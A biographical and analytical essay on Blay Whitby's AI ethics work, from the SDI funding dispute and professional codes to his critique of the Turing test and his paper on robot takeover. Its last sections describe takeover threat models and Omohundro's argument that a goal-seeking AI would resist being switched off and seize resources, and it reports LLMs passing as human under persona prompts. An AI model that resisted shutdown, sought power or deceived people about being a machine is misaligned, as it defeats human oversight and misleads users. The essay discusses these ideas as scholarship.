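# Blay Whitby: career and work on the ethics of artificial intelligence

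## Training, posts at Sussex and public roles

Blay Whitby is a British philosopher at the University of Sussex who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He has published on the subject since 1988, starting with a book on the professional duties of people who build AI systems. He later argued against the Turing test as a goal for AI research, asked whether people would accept moral judgements from a machine, and warned about robots that look after children. He trained in both philosophy and AI, and at Sussex he has worked mainly among computer scientists.

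### Education and early work

Whitby read Philosophy, Politics and Economics at New College, Oxford, and graduated in 1974 with first-class honours. He later took an MA in philosophy and an MSc in knowledge-based systems at Sussex. The author's note in his *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (1996) lists the Oxford degree as an MA too, because Oxford lets its Bachelors of Arts convert their degree to an MA after some years, with no further study.

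A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program that gives advice by applying facts and rules collected from human specialists. These programs were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. Sharon Wood, later a colleague of Whitby's, designed one for trainee teachers and described it in a guide to Sussex staff edited by Eglen and Noble (1997). She first worked out what experienced school tutors know about classrooms, such as which events affect a lesson's outcome and what probably led up to them. The program was meant to use that knowledge to address the cause of a trainee's problem as well as its symptoms. Work of this kind could lead an engineer to ethics, because if the advice does harm, the blame could lie with the specialist, the programmer or the person who followed it. Whitby's 1996 book deals with the question of who is to blame, among others.

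Whitby completed his doctorate much later, with a thesis at Middlesex University called *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Some sources date it to 2003, but his entry in PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives 2004. The 1997 staff guide lists only a BA, MA and MSc after his name. The thesis probably drew on old interests, since by then he had been publishing on AI for about fifteen years and his 1996 book has a chapter with almost the same title.

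Few details are available about Whitby's employment before Sussex. Ennals (1989), discussing Whitby's first book in *Book Reviews*, traced its outlook to his experience in the Royal Air Force (RAF), in industry and as a philosophy student. Ennals also mentioned a period of research and research management at the SEAKE Centre of Brighton Polytechnic, now the University of Brighton. He gave no dates or ranks, so the order and length of these jobs remain uncertain. British AI researchers had split in 1985 over whether to take American military money, and Whitby had himself worked for the military, in the RAF, before he took up the subject of professional duty.

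Whitby also remained interested in aviation. One of the three recent publications he chose for the 1997 staff guide is a chapter on maps and aeronautical navigation. In *Blay Whitby*, a research statement still on the Sussex website in July 2026, he says he has "a keen interest in aviation and aviation research issues".

### Cognitive science at Sussex

Whitby was based in the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences (COGS), which had four subject groups: computer science and AI, linguistics, philosophy, and psychology. Eglen and Noble's guide covers almost sixty teachers and researchers but leaves out Sussex philosophers and psychologists who belonged to other schools.

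Cognitive science combines psychology, computing and philosophy because it starts from the proposal that thinking is a kind of information processing. If this is right, a psychologist with a theory of how people see, or how they understand a sentence, can write the theory as a program and run it. Where the program fails, the theory probably has a gap. The work also helps programmers, since people and animals already do many of the things programmers want machines to do. Philosophers ask whether the proposal is true, and what would follow about minds if it were.

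For example, David Young, a lecturer in AI at COGS, studied optic flow, the way an image shifts and stretches as the viewer moves, to find out what information it offers for controlling an action. He thought the theory was relevant to both robots and human skills, and he also studied how people time actions such as crossing a road or intercepting a moving object. Several people at Sussex had careers that spanned more than one subject. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher, had held the university's chair in AI and cognitive science before moving to Birmingham. Margaret Boden was professor of philosophy and psychology, and her stated interests in 1997 included creativity, the philosophy of AI and the social implications of AI, Whitby's own subject.

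Whitby belonged to the computer science and AI group, although he had first trained in another field. Staff could choose the headings under which the guide indexed their work, and he chose human-computer interaction and the philosophy of mind. The guide had no heading for ethics, though it had separate ones for concurrency, computer vision and historical linguistics. The editors warned that their headings were not exhaustive, but the omission suggests that ethics was a small subject in the department.

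Whitby's career at Sussex has to be pieced together from notes written at different times. In 1996 he was a visiting lecturer in AI who also worked as a freelance writer and sat on the editorial board of the journal *Law, Computers and Artificial Intelligence*. By March 1997 he was a tutorial fellow in computer science and AI. An undated author's note from Simon & Schuster describes him as a lecturer on cognitive science and AI who had taught AI "for nearly two decades". The note lists two books by him, and his third, a beginner's guide to AI, came out in 2003, so the note probably dates from about then. If so, he began teaching in the mid-1980s, before he had published a book.

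COGS ceased to be a school in the early 2000s, and its successor is the Centre for Cognitive Science. The University of Sussex's *Dr Blay Whitby* listed him in May 2026 as an associate in Informatics, within the School of Engineering and Informatics, and a visiting lecturer in the Centre for Cognitive Science, so he kept a connection with both sides of the old school. His PhilPeople entry lists him as regular faculty, but the university is the better authority on its own appointments.

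His account of his research changed very little over these years. In 1997 he wrote that it centred on the social and ethical implications of computing and AI, and that he was keen for people in the field to take a more professional and responsible attitude to their work. His 2026 statement opens with the same two sentences. Part of the reason must be that university web pages are rarely updated, since the statement still counts multimedia among the new technologies. But the publications listed in the University of Sussex's *Blay Whitby* fit the account fairly well. They begin with the 1988 book on professionalism, and in one of the 2010 articles he complains that robot nannies are oversold and unregulated.

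In 1997 Whitby also worked on what he called human-centred technology, which he thought raised apparently new ethical questions, such as how to respond to crimes in a virtual world. The later statement drops that field and adds an interest in the technical and philosophical questions that arise when people apply AI to morality itself, the subject of several of his papers from 2007 onwards.

### The AISB quarterly

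In 1997 Whitby was also editing the quarterly of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), the British learned society for AI and cognitive science. He explained in the staff guide that a responsible attitude to AI included an active interest in how the public perceives the field, and that he had become editor partly for that reason. The post also gave him a regular way to reach AI researchers, whose habits he wanted to change.

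Whitby edited the quarterly for at least six years or so, if there was no break, but the exact first and last years are unclear. Simon & Schuster's author note, from about 2003, still lists him as editor and calls the quarterly "Britain's foremost AI journal", which is best read as a publisher promoting its author. The society has since stopped publishing the quarterly, and a newer periodical, *Discussions*, has taken its place. Back issues remain available through AISB's *Quarterly Issues*.

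For AISB's 2013 convention, Whitby and the philosopher Joel Parthemore edited a volume on mental illness from the standpoint of enactivism, the view that a mind consists in a living creature's active interaction with its surroundings and cannot be understood as something confined to the head. The two also co-wrote two papers about what it would take to hold a machine responsible for its actions.

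### Advisory work, teaching and art

Whitby wrote *Principles of Robotics* with Boden and twelve others. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research, issued it in 2011, and the journal *Connection Science* printed the text in 2017.

His other public roles are harder to establish. In an undated *Biography* on his own website, Whitby lists seats on the advisory board of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI and the strategic ethics committee of BCS (formerly the British Computer Society), the professional body for people who work in computing. He also says he advises the Royal Academy of Engineering on ethics and serves the European Commission as an ethics expert.

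Of Whitby's public roles, outside records help to check only his seat on the advisory board of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which is not current. All-party groups are informal bodies that members of the Commons and the Lords run around a shared interest. The one on AI started in January 2017, so Whitby cannot have written the biography in its present form before then. Its advisory board meets four times a year to comment on the group's work and help its officers to plan. APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's brochure of June 2026, does not list Whitby among the board's twenty members. Four of them come from universities and most of the rest from companies. The list in *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, by the Big Innovation Centre, a think tank that runs the group's office, suggests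 that he was not on the board in October 2025 either.

None of this is evidence against his having served earlier, because the board's membership changes quickly. Of the 24 people on it in October 2025, ten had left by the following June. Whitby most likely served on it at some point after 2017 and left before the autumn of 2025.

The evidence for the other three roles is Whitby's own account, and the biography is undated, so it does not show whether he still holds them. The roles are plausible for someone with his record. For example, the Commission recruits outside experts to review the ethics of research projects that apply for its funding, and his title there may well refer to such work. The bodies concerned could confirm his present position.

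The same caution applies to his teaching outside Sussex. Whitby says that he lectures at Imperial College London, Ada College, and Brighton and Sussex Medical School, and that he holds a visiting professorship at the Technical University of Vienna. Ada is a digital skills college that takes students from age sixteen, while the medical school trains doctors, who may later work with the advice systems and care robots that Whitby has written about.

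He has also put considerable effort into reaching people who are not students. According to Simon & Schuster's note, he regularly comments on AI for CNN and other media, and in his own biography he mentions frequent talks in community settings. Some of this work took the form of art. At a conference in Brighton in 2009, he and the artist Anna Dumitriu presented a paper on the Institute of Unnecessary Research, a project that used art and performance to engage the public in science. That year they also presented a paper on beliefs, learning and embodied experience to a section of the British Psychological Society meeting in Oxford. In 2010 they published a two-page piece with John Holder and Pia Tikka, "Enactive Dialectics", in *Leonardo*, a journal for work between art and science.

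## How he came to AI ethics: military funding and professional responsibility

Whitby's 1988 book and a 1987 paper he co-wrote on accidental nuclear war both grew out of the argument among British researchers over American military funding. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Earlier missile defences could protect a single city or missile silo, but SDI aimed to shield the whole United States by attacking nuclear missiles all along their flight path. It would have needed computers to control it.

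According to Kandiah and Staerck's *The British Response to SDI* (2005), the United States invited its allies to join the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1985, and Britain agreed to take part on 6 December that year. Margaret Thatcher's government backed the research but wanted any deployment to be negotiated. British AI researchers then had to decide whether to accept its funding.

### The dispute of 1985

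The money was tempting because British research funds were low. In *British Research and Star Wars*, Frank Barnaby put government spending on research and development in 1987 at £4.6 billion. Of this, 52% went to military work and 21% to other government departments, which left £1.2 billion for researchers outside government. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary who signed the agreement, had predicted that SDI would bring Britain $1.5 billion of business, a little over £1 billion at Barnaby's exchange rate. That was nearly as much as researchers outside government received in a year, although the contracts would presumably have run for several years and gone partly to companies.

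The money also brought a risk of secrecy. In February 1986 Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, reported that academics there expected American officials to put some of their research on a list of militarily critical technologies, which would restrict its use and publication. They feared this would affect civil projects as well as military ones. A spokesman for the American embassy told the paper that the US had no legal right to make Britain classify research, but that the two governments could do it together.

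Some researchers refused outright. At Berkeley, Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) promised in *Statement on Star Wars* not to apply for or accept SDI money, and asked other scientists to do the same. In Britain, Richard Ennals, who later reviewed Whitby's first book, resigned as a research manager in the Alvey Programme, the government's scheme for advanced computing. In *Star Wars*, Ennals (1986) then attacked British participation. Kirkus Reviews called the book "a poor excuse for objective commentary", and Ennals himself later described it as polemical and partisan.

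On 13 December 1985, a week after Britain joined SDI, the British Computer Society (BCS) held a meeting about it, chaired by Margaret Boden of Sussex. The speakers included Ennals and the philosopher Bernard Williams. According to *Professional and technical responsibility of BCS members* (1986), the main question was what members should do if invited to join a project they believed was infeasible. Participants also discussed whether speculative ventures such as SDI would distract researchers from essential work.

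This was a clever way to put the question, because people who disagreed about nuclear deterrence could still discuss it. An engineer who thinks a system cannot work has a duty to tell the client, whatever the system is for. But SDI was still at the research stage, and people do research partly to find out what is possible. Someone who thought the complete shield impossible could honestly take SDI money to improve missile tracking, provided they told the funder what they thought of the larger plan. So doubts about feasibility obliged researchers to speak up, but only sometimes gave them a reason to refuse the money.

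Looking back in *Book Reviews*, Ennals thought the dispute had divided AI researchers over professional ethics. For some, talk of professional ethics was a smokescreen that saved them from taking personal responsibility. Others believed that professionals have responsibilities beyond those of an ordinary citizen, which is the view Whitby takes in his work.

People with such concerns had begun to organise before the BCS meeting. British groups called Computing and Social Responsibility started in Edinburgh in 1984 and at Imperial and Sussex in 1985. They resembled Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American body that had begun in 1981 (Finn and DuPont, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, 2020). The secretary of the Imperial group told Felix he hoped people would tell visiting American analysts as little as possible. It is unclear whether Whitby was involved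 in the Sussex group, but his 1987 paper referred readers to the Edinburgh and American groups for more information.

### Another moonrise

Whitby also drew on a technical argument from the Edinburgh group. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, which Henry Thompson wrote with the group, argues against "launch on warning", the policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as computers detect an enemy launch. Some planners hoped expert systems could make this decision, since people would be too slow.

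Thompson's main example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960. A radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on the United States, and the officer in command needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that there was no attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon. By the time Thompson was writing, both sides in Europe had missiles within eight minutes' flying time of their targets, so a check that took as long as the one in 1960 would have ended after the missiles landed.

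Thompson argued that the problem would remain even if the hardware never failed and the program did exactly what its specification required. The specification would still be incomplete, because its designers must list in advance the situations the system could meet and the right response to each. In his example, a billing program subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used and sends a bill for the rest. If the customer has used nothing since the last payment, the program correctly follows its rule and sends a bill for £0.00, because nobody anticipated that situation.

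A company that sends a silly bill can apologise and correct the rule, so its specification improves with each mistake. Launch on warning does not allow this, because the first serious mistake could start a war. Thompson did not think simulation would help much either, because the designers would build it from the same incomplete list of situations. He concluded that automatic systems should not make decisions without human supervision when the circumstances are too varied to list and a mistake cannot be corrected. He applied this to nuclear reactor safety systems as well.

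The argument is convincing for the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules people wrote by hand. Thompson went further and wrote that such control would never be reliable. That is harder to prove, since a program can learn from examples without anyone listing every case. But a launch system would have no examples of real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, and its makers could not test it in use. A fair comparison would also include the mistakes human officers make.

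### Military money for research on accidents

Whitby wrote his 1987 paper on accidental nuclear war with Masoud Yazdani, an AI researcher at Exeter. They cited Thompson, and they repeated the point that complexity and sensitivity to context make such programs extremely difficult to write. Their main subject was what AI researchers should do about military money, and they described three positions that their colleagues had taken:

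- Many accepted military money as necessary for the survival of AI research, and regarded the military's intentions as an unavoidable evil.
- Others accepted it as long as the work did not involve developing, producing or using weapons of mass destruction.
- One group refused military funding of any kind.

Yazdani and Whitby rejected complete refusal and chose the intermediate view. They argued that some work in AI could improve understanding of accidents when people interact with complicated technology, and that such research would make a nuclear war started by a computer less likely. They therefore wanted the military to be more far-sighted and to support basic research in AI.

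This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that the military should pay for it. If studying accidents makes war less likely, it would also do so with funding from a civil research council. The argument works only if the research would otherwise go unfunded. Barnaby's figures partly support this, since more than half of the government's research spending was already military. Yazdani and Whitby could also have replied that an army knows more than anyone else about its own near misses, and that researchers need its cooperation to study them.

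Secrecy is a more serious problem. Research on accidents prevents them only if the people who run dangerous systems can read it. Those people included Soviet officers, whose false alarms were as dangerous as American ones. If a military funder classified the results, much of the benefit that justified taking the money would be lost. The intermediate view would be safer if it also required that researchers remain free to publish.

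It is also unclear whether the intermediate view permitted work on SDI. SDI's supporters described it as a defence against weapons of mass destruction, so a researcher could accept the rule and still take SDI money. Its opponents thought that the technology could not be limited to defence. Ennals told Felix that it would be easier to use against cities than against moving missiles, while the embassy spokesman doubted that the lasers would be powerful enough. A researcher had to judge whether the lasers could be used against cities before applying the rule.

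Refusing all military funding was also hard in practice. Ennals pointed out in his review that most British electronics companies made their profits from work for the Ministry of Defence, so a researcher who turned down military contracts could still receive the same money through a company. This is probably the best argument for judging a project more by its purpose than by its funder, as Yazdani and Whitby did.

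### Who should write a code for AI

Whitby then turned from military funding to professional standards in general. In *Professionalism and AI* (Whitby, 1988), he argued that everyone working in AI should now take professionalism seriously. Standards would be difficult to establish, but he expected pressure from various directions for a code to show that people were working responsibly, so AI would get codes whether or not it was ready for them. He concluded that these codes would be largely worthless unless people working at the "sharp end" of AI produced them.

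Whitby cited an earlier attempt to set standards, which helps to explain why doing so is hard. In *Raising the Standards of AI Products* (1985), Alan Bundy, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, and Richard Clutterbuck, a social scientist at Sussex, proposed an association of AI companies with a code of practice. They worried that "charlatans and incompetents" would sell useless products during the boom in expert systems and discredit the whole field.

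They found malpractice harder to define in AI than in insurance or architecture. Nobody expects a medical program to diagnose every disease correctly, but a program that works only on slight variations of the seller's demonstration is a fraud. It is hard to say where between these two a product becomes unacceptable. Sellers could also claim that a program "understands" English and then, if challenged, argue about what the word means. A full account of what a program cannot do might reveal trade secrets.

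Bundy and Clutterbuck therefore kept their code general. Under it, sellers were to describe a product's abilities and limits as accurately as they could, including its known bugs, what would happen if it failed, how much skill the user needed, and any social or legal implications they could assess. A panel would hear complaints and give reasons for its decisions, so that the cases would gradually show what a reasonable seller does. The panel could reprimand a member or order compensation, but its main penalty was expulsion, after which a company could go on trading but without the association's good name.

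The plan shows what Whitby's practitioners could contribute. Someone who has built an expert system can tell a normal limitation from a rigged demonstration. An outsider could easily write a rule that no legitimate product would meet, or one too vague to exclude any product.

Practitioners also have an interest in lenient rules. Bundy and Clutterbuck saw the danger that their association would turn into a trade protection society that made excuses for its members. Their remedy was that more principled companies could leave and found a rival association. But this works only if customers can tell the two associations apart, and the original was supposed to help customers who could not easily judge quality themselves. Whitby's claim survives the objection if it means only that a good code needs practitioners among its authors, but it is much less plausible if it means that they should write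 the code alone.

A code also needs a means of enforcement. The University of Oxford's *Professional codes of ethics* lists sanctions by a professional body, limits on membership, legal consequences in worse cases, and people's respect for that body. Expulsion is a severe penalty in professions that require membership to practise, but AI researchers need no licence. Bundy and Clutterbuck admitted that neither their association nor academic peer review covered government organisations such as the military. Their code would therefore not have settled the dispute over SDI.

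### The handbook and its reviewer

Whitby dealt with these questions at greater length in his first book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* (1988). It covers the effects of military funding, the law on AI, AI's effects in the workplace and a code of professional conduct for the field.

In his 1989 review, Ennals called the book a valuable contribution. He found it more detached, tentative and philosophical than his own book on SDI, and thought the detachment helped Whitby to consider different viewpoints. But he objected to the word "handbook", because the book would not prepare graduates for the complex moral decisions they could face within weeks of starting work. He wanted hard cases and suggested several. In one, an AI professional discovers financial malpractice at a defence contractor. In another, a financial institution makes vast profits by switching off the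 part of a program that explains its decisions to ordinary users.

This criticism is fair, and Whitby's own position makes it more damaging. If standards in AI are too hard to state in advance, professionals have to learn them from particular cases, as Bundy and Clutterbuck had proposed. And since Whitby thinks only practitioners can write a useful code, he ought to show the decisions they face. A general discussion can still help readers see which questions to ask, and Ennals thought the book did this well.

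Ennals also complained that Whitby offered no worked alternative to the research he questioned. Ennals thought dissidents had to show, with practical examples, what acceptable AI research would look like. He conceded that this was difficult when the people they opposed controlled most of the funding, and that the case studies published so far, including some from a book he had co-edited, did not provide an alternative.

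### From professionals to the public

By 1996 Whitby was writing for a wider audience. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, he starts from the belief that almost everyone makes decisions that shape the effects of technology, so everyone should discuss them. He argues that people neglect those effects because new computer technology is mostly silent and hidden, under the bonnet of a car or inside a washing machine.

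Two of the book's chapters are about AI and the law, subtitled "Learning to speak each other's language" and "Proceed with Caution". The publisher's description includes the questions of who is to blame for harmful advice and what programmers and other technicians owe to the public. The second question was the subject of the 1988 book.

The next part of the book turns from the people who build machines to the machines themselves. Two chapters cover how a computer could represent moral reasoning and what would follow if it did. These are probably the chapters that use conceptual dependency, a method of breaking down the meaning of sentences into a small number of basic actions. A third chapter discusses what moral duties and rights intelligent artefacts might have. The three chapters take up nearly forty pages, about a third of the text, and Whitby returned to their subject in his later papers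 on machines that give moral advice. The book also has a chapter against the Turing test and one on ethics in virtual reality.

In 1999 the journal *Minds and Machines* printed Stacey Edgar's review of *Reflections*. *Stacey L. Edgar, Morality and Machines*, Whitby's review of Edgar's textbook on computer ethics, appeared just before it in the same issue (Whitby, 1999). The exchange suggests that few people were then writing books on the subject.

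Whitby's third book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide*, is an introduction for readers who are new to the subject.

### A European code of 2025

Whitby was right that pressure for codes would come. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a recent test of his claim about who writes them. It covers transparency, copyright and the safety of the most advanced AI models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including lawyers, policy researchers and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern machine learning. AI companies were among the many organisations that commented. So practitioners took part in the drafting, but the companies that build the largest models did not control the text.

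Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it while Meta refused. Companies that refuse still have the duties behind the code, because these come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that puts such models on the European market. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The code therefore has some practical force, mostly from the law. Bundy and Clutterbuck foresaw this possibility in 1985, when they suggested that their association might one day seek legal powers, so that a company that broke their code would be presumed at fault in court.

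## Intelligence, imitation and the prediction of a robot takeover

In his 1988 book on professionalism, Whitby argued that programs that imitate people were unlikely to be profitable or safe. He went further in a 1990 paper for a colloquium on the mathematician Alan Turing, urging AI researchers to give up the Turing test. Oxford University Press published the paper in 1996 as *The Turing Test: AI's Biggest Blind Alley?* The 1997 web version is titled *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*.

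### The case against the imitation game

Turing described the test in 1950 as an "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and preferred to ask whether a computer could do well in the game. He expected that by the end of the century computers would deceive the interrogator 30% of the time.

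Many readers took the game as an operational definition of intelligence, one that defines a thing by a test it must pass. Whitby thought Turing's paper had inspired AI researchers at first but had distracted them from about 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that kept a conversation going largely by turning the user's own words into questions. He blamed misreadings of the paper for three mistaken assertions:

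- A machine is intelligent, or nearly so, if it can deceive a person in conversation.
- The best way to define intelligence is by an operational test such as the imitation game.
- Building a machine to do well in the game is genuine, perhaps even useful, AI research.

Whitby's main evidence against the idea that deception amounts to intelligence was the program ELIZA. It deceived people fairly well but was no closer to intelligence than more sophisticated programs that deceived nobody. He concluded that work like ELIZA was research into how to produce illusions in people.

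Whitby admitted that few researchers would openly defend work on the imitation game as useful research. But he thought Turing's influence was so great that the idea could still affect them at a "subconscious or subcultural level". This is hard to check. Whitby named hardly any research that the test had misdirected, apart from ELIZA and PARRY, an early 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient, so his history of the field rests more on impression than on documented evidence.

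He also saw two defects in the game as a definition. It is all or nothing, so researchers cannot tell what partial success would look like, and it gives no direct indication of how to succeed. The first objection is too strong, because Turing's forecast was a percentage and researchers can compare how often different machines deceive the interrogator. But a programmer cannot learn from a percentage what the machine lacks or what to try next, and early research needs that guidance most.

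Whitby wanted researchers to study intelligence the way engineers had studied flight. He had already made this comparison in a 1987 paper with Masoud Yazdani, "Building Birds out of Beer Cans". Some aviation pioneers, notably Otto Lilienthal, observed birds closely, but Whitby thought the Wright brothers succeeded because they experimented thoroughly while their rivals based aircraft on incomplete theories. Aerodynamics then helped to explain how birds fly. Many biologists had believed that soaring birds rose because the sun heated the air in their hollow bones, until a young pilot used rising air to climb in a glider in 1928. Engineers still could not build a practical aircraft with flapping wings when Whitby was writing, but this hardly mattered because fast long-distance travel did not require one.

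On this view AI had no equivalent of aerodynamics, an account of intelligence that refers to neither people nor machines. Whitby had no such account either, and suggested only that an intelligent thing must be able to form clear goals. He advised researchers to stop building "intellectual statues" and build tools, which might resemble a workbench or run unnoticed. The cognitive scientist Robert French similarly wrote in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) that computers should interact with people and not imitate them. Whitby had cited French's earlier criticism of the test.

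### Turing's paper as a study of human attitudes

Whitby did not blame Turing for the blind alley. He connected the game with Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers inferred the physical structure of the German Enigma machine from patterns in its coded messages. The interrogator in the game has a similar task, inferring a physical difference between the players only from what they type. Whitby argued that if a machine's messages are as hard to tell from a person's as a man's are from a woman's, physical differences cannot matter much to whether the machine thinks.

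He then read the whole paper as mainly about human attitudes. When people call something intelligent, they accept obligations towards it, so the label is moral and social as well as technical. On this reading, Turing wanted to know how people would react to a machine that succeeded in the game, and whether they would change what they meant by "thinking". Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, has since defended the related view that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent.

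The historical claim in this reading is weak. Whitby wrote that Turing was always careful to call the procedure a "game", and that commentators turned it into a test. A student whose AI course used the essay objected in a 2011 blog post, *Misreading the Turing Test, or stumbling around in Blind Alleys*, that Turing repeatedly treats the game as a test. The student was right, and Turing even writes that if telepathy exists, "it will be necessary to tighten our test up". Whitby also dismissed the question of Turing's intention as a distraction, but a few paragraphs later explained what Turing had intended the game to show. His reading works better as a proposal for how to use Turing's paper today.

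### The forecast that failed

Whitby ended by predicting that success in the imitation game would "probably never be achieved", partly because a machine built for it would have little practical use. He also doubted that success would emerge on its own once computers had enough memory and speed.

Jones and Bergen (2025) refuted him about thirty years later in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which reported experiments with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research.

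Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The journal *PNAS* published the work in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 1,023 games of this length. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

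| Machine | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance, which is stricter than Turing's 30%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed overall by Turing's figure, even without the persona. More time did not help the interrogators much. In a further 396 games of fifteen minutes each, they chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time.

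Whitby could reply that he had doubted whether any machine would pass the test "in its entirety", and that fifteen minutes with an untrained interrogator is not the whole test. An expert with a day to ask questions might still be better at identifying the machine. But Whitby was rejecting Turing's forecast, which machines have now comfortably exceeded, though about 25 years later than Turing predicted.

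His claim about usefulness has held up only slightly better. Dolan (2026) points out in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that people use the same kind of model to write emails, think of ideas and write software. These are the practical tasks that Whitby wanted AI to do, and a chatbot will normally say that it is a machine. He was right that people would mostly want tools, but he wrongly assumed that a machine able to imitate people would be a separate machine with no other purpose.

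Language models also weaken his comparison with flight. They learn by predicting what people have written, which is a kind of imitation, and their makers did not first need a theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics. Copying human output has been one of the most productive methods in AI. The comparison still holds for the models' internal design, since nobody built them by copying the brain cell by cell.

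Whitby warned that a machine able to pass the Turing test could have "dangerous side-effects", and the UC San Diego experimenters shared his concern. In the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that many people would like to use bots to get others to reveal their social security numbers or buy a product.

None of this makes the test a good definition of intelligence. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o when GPT-4o was given no persona, although only GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of humanity tended to be right. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems.

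Whitby had made a similar point, using French's argument that the game tests cultural similarity. The results fit that argument, since the students were better than the Prolific participants at spotting machines, possibly because they could ask about campus life. Whitby also denied that an intelligent machine would have to be able to pass, since nobody uses the test to decide whether a person from another culture is intelligent, and using it on a machine would be just as unfair.

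### Whether robots could take over

A machine that can imitate people may still have no power over them, but by the late 1990s several scientists were predicting that machines would dominate humanity. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998) that machines would soon be far more intelligent than people and therefore rule them. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted "species dominance" by machines in a 1999 draft of *The Artilect War*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made similar technical forecasts in *Mind Children* (1988) but was more cheerful about them.

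Whitby and Oliver (2000) answered all three in "How to Avoid a Robot Takeover". They were concerned that journalists would sensationalise these predictions and that other people would use them to argue for restricting or banning AI research. They distinguished three ways in which machines might come to dominate:

- **Tyranny:** machines exert power over people directly and against their will.
- **Cultural reliance:** people care more about comfort than control and hand over power more or less willingly. In his 1988 book Whitby had called this the search for a "warm electric blanket".
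- **Co-evolution:** people and machines both change until people depend on the machines, perhaps so much that prediction becomes worthless.

Whitby and Oliver also distinguished takeover from overtaking. Machines overtake people if they surpass them in ability, which need not give them any power. A very advanced society of machines might avoid contact with people. They thought that worrying about overtaking alone was a matter of human vanity.

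Their argument concentrates on tyranny, which they conceded is possible because nobody can rule out a technical breakthrough. The social scientist Perri 6 (6 is his surname) had denied even this in 1999. He argued that robots would need vast knowledge of the world, judgement and the ability to act together to gain power. Judgement takes analogy and lateral thinking as well as logic, and purely rational agents find it harder to cooperate than agents who share a culture. He concluded that robots could gain power only by becoming "machine persons", full members of human society, and that this would not be a takeover because they would rise by means that people typically accept as legitimate.

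Whitby and Oliver replied that robots could still acquire knowledge, though it might take a lot of resources. They added in a note that experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, suggested that some moral behaviour is rational and that programmers could build it into machines. A simpler answer to 6 is that full members of human society have often seized power by force, so becoming a person would not stop a robot from being a tyrant.

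Whitby and Oliver then turned to Warwick's claim that intelligence is enough for power. They pointed out in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* that the most intelligent or knowledgeable people do not rule human societies, and that other factors matter at least as much. This is true, but it is weak evidence about machines far more intelligent than anyone. Bostrom (2012) observed in *The Superintelligent Will* that human beings differ little from one another compared with all the minds that could exist. A better comparison might be people and chimpanzees, since there the more intelligent species does have the power. Even so, people owe much of that power to language and cooperation, so Whitby and Oliver were right that an isolated intelligence would need something more.

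Their most important premise was that machines able to dominate people would not necessarily want to. They complained that almost every writer on the subject assumed such machines would, and suspected these writers of projecting human ambitions onto them. Gaining power would take great effort, and they saw no reason why a robot would make it. Malevolent people might program a robot to seek power, but that would be the familiar problem of human malevolence.

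Whitby and Oliver concluded from these premises that a takeover is neither inevitable nor probable. Their argument is good support for the first claim, but the second needs more. They chose not to estimate how likely the necessary technology was, and relied partly on their confidence that people in power would take sensible precautions.

They also thought that people who could avoid tyranny could very probably avoid the other two forms of domination. That does not follow from the point about motives, because a tyrant has to want power, but people could come to rely on machines that want nothing.

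### Whether machines would need to want power

The main objection to the premise about motives is that a machine might seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In his *AGI-08 Talk*, he gave the example of a chess robot. The robot cannot play chess if someone turns it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to take resources, even if others need them. Nobody has to program it to seek dominance if it has the goal of playing chess and can plan.

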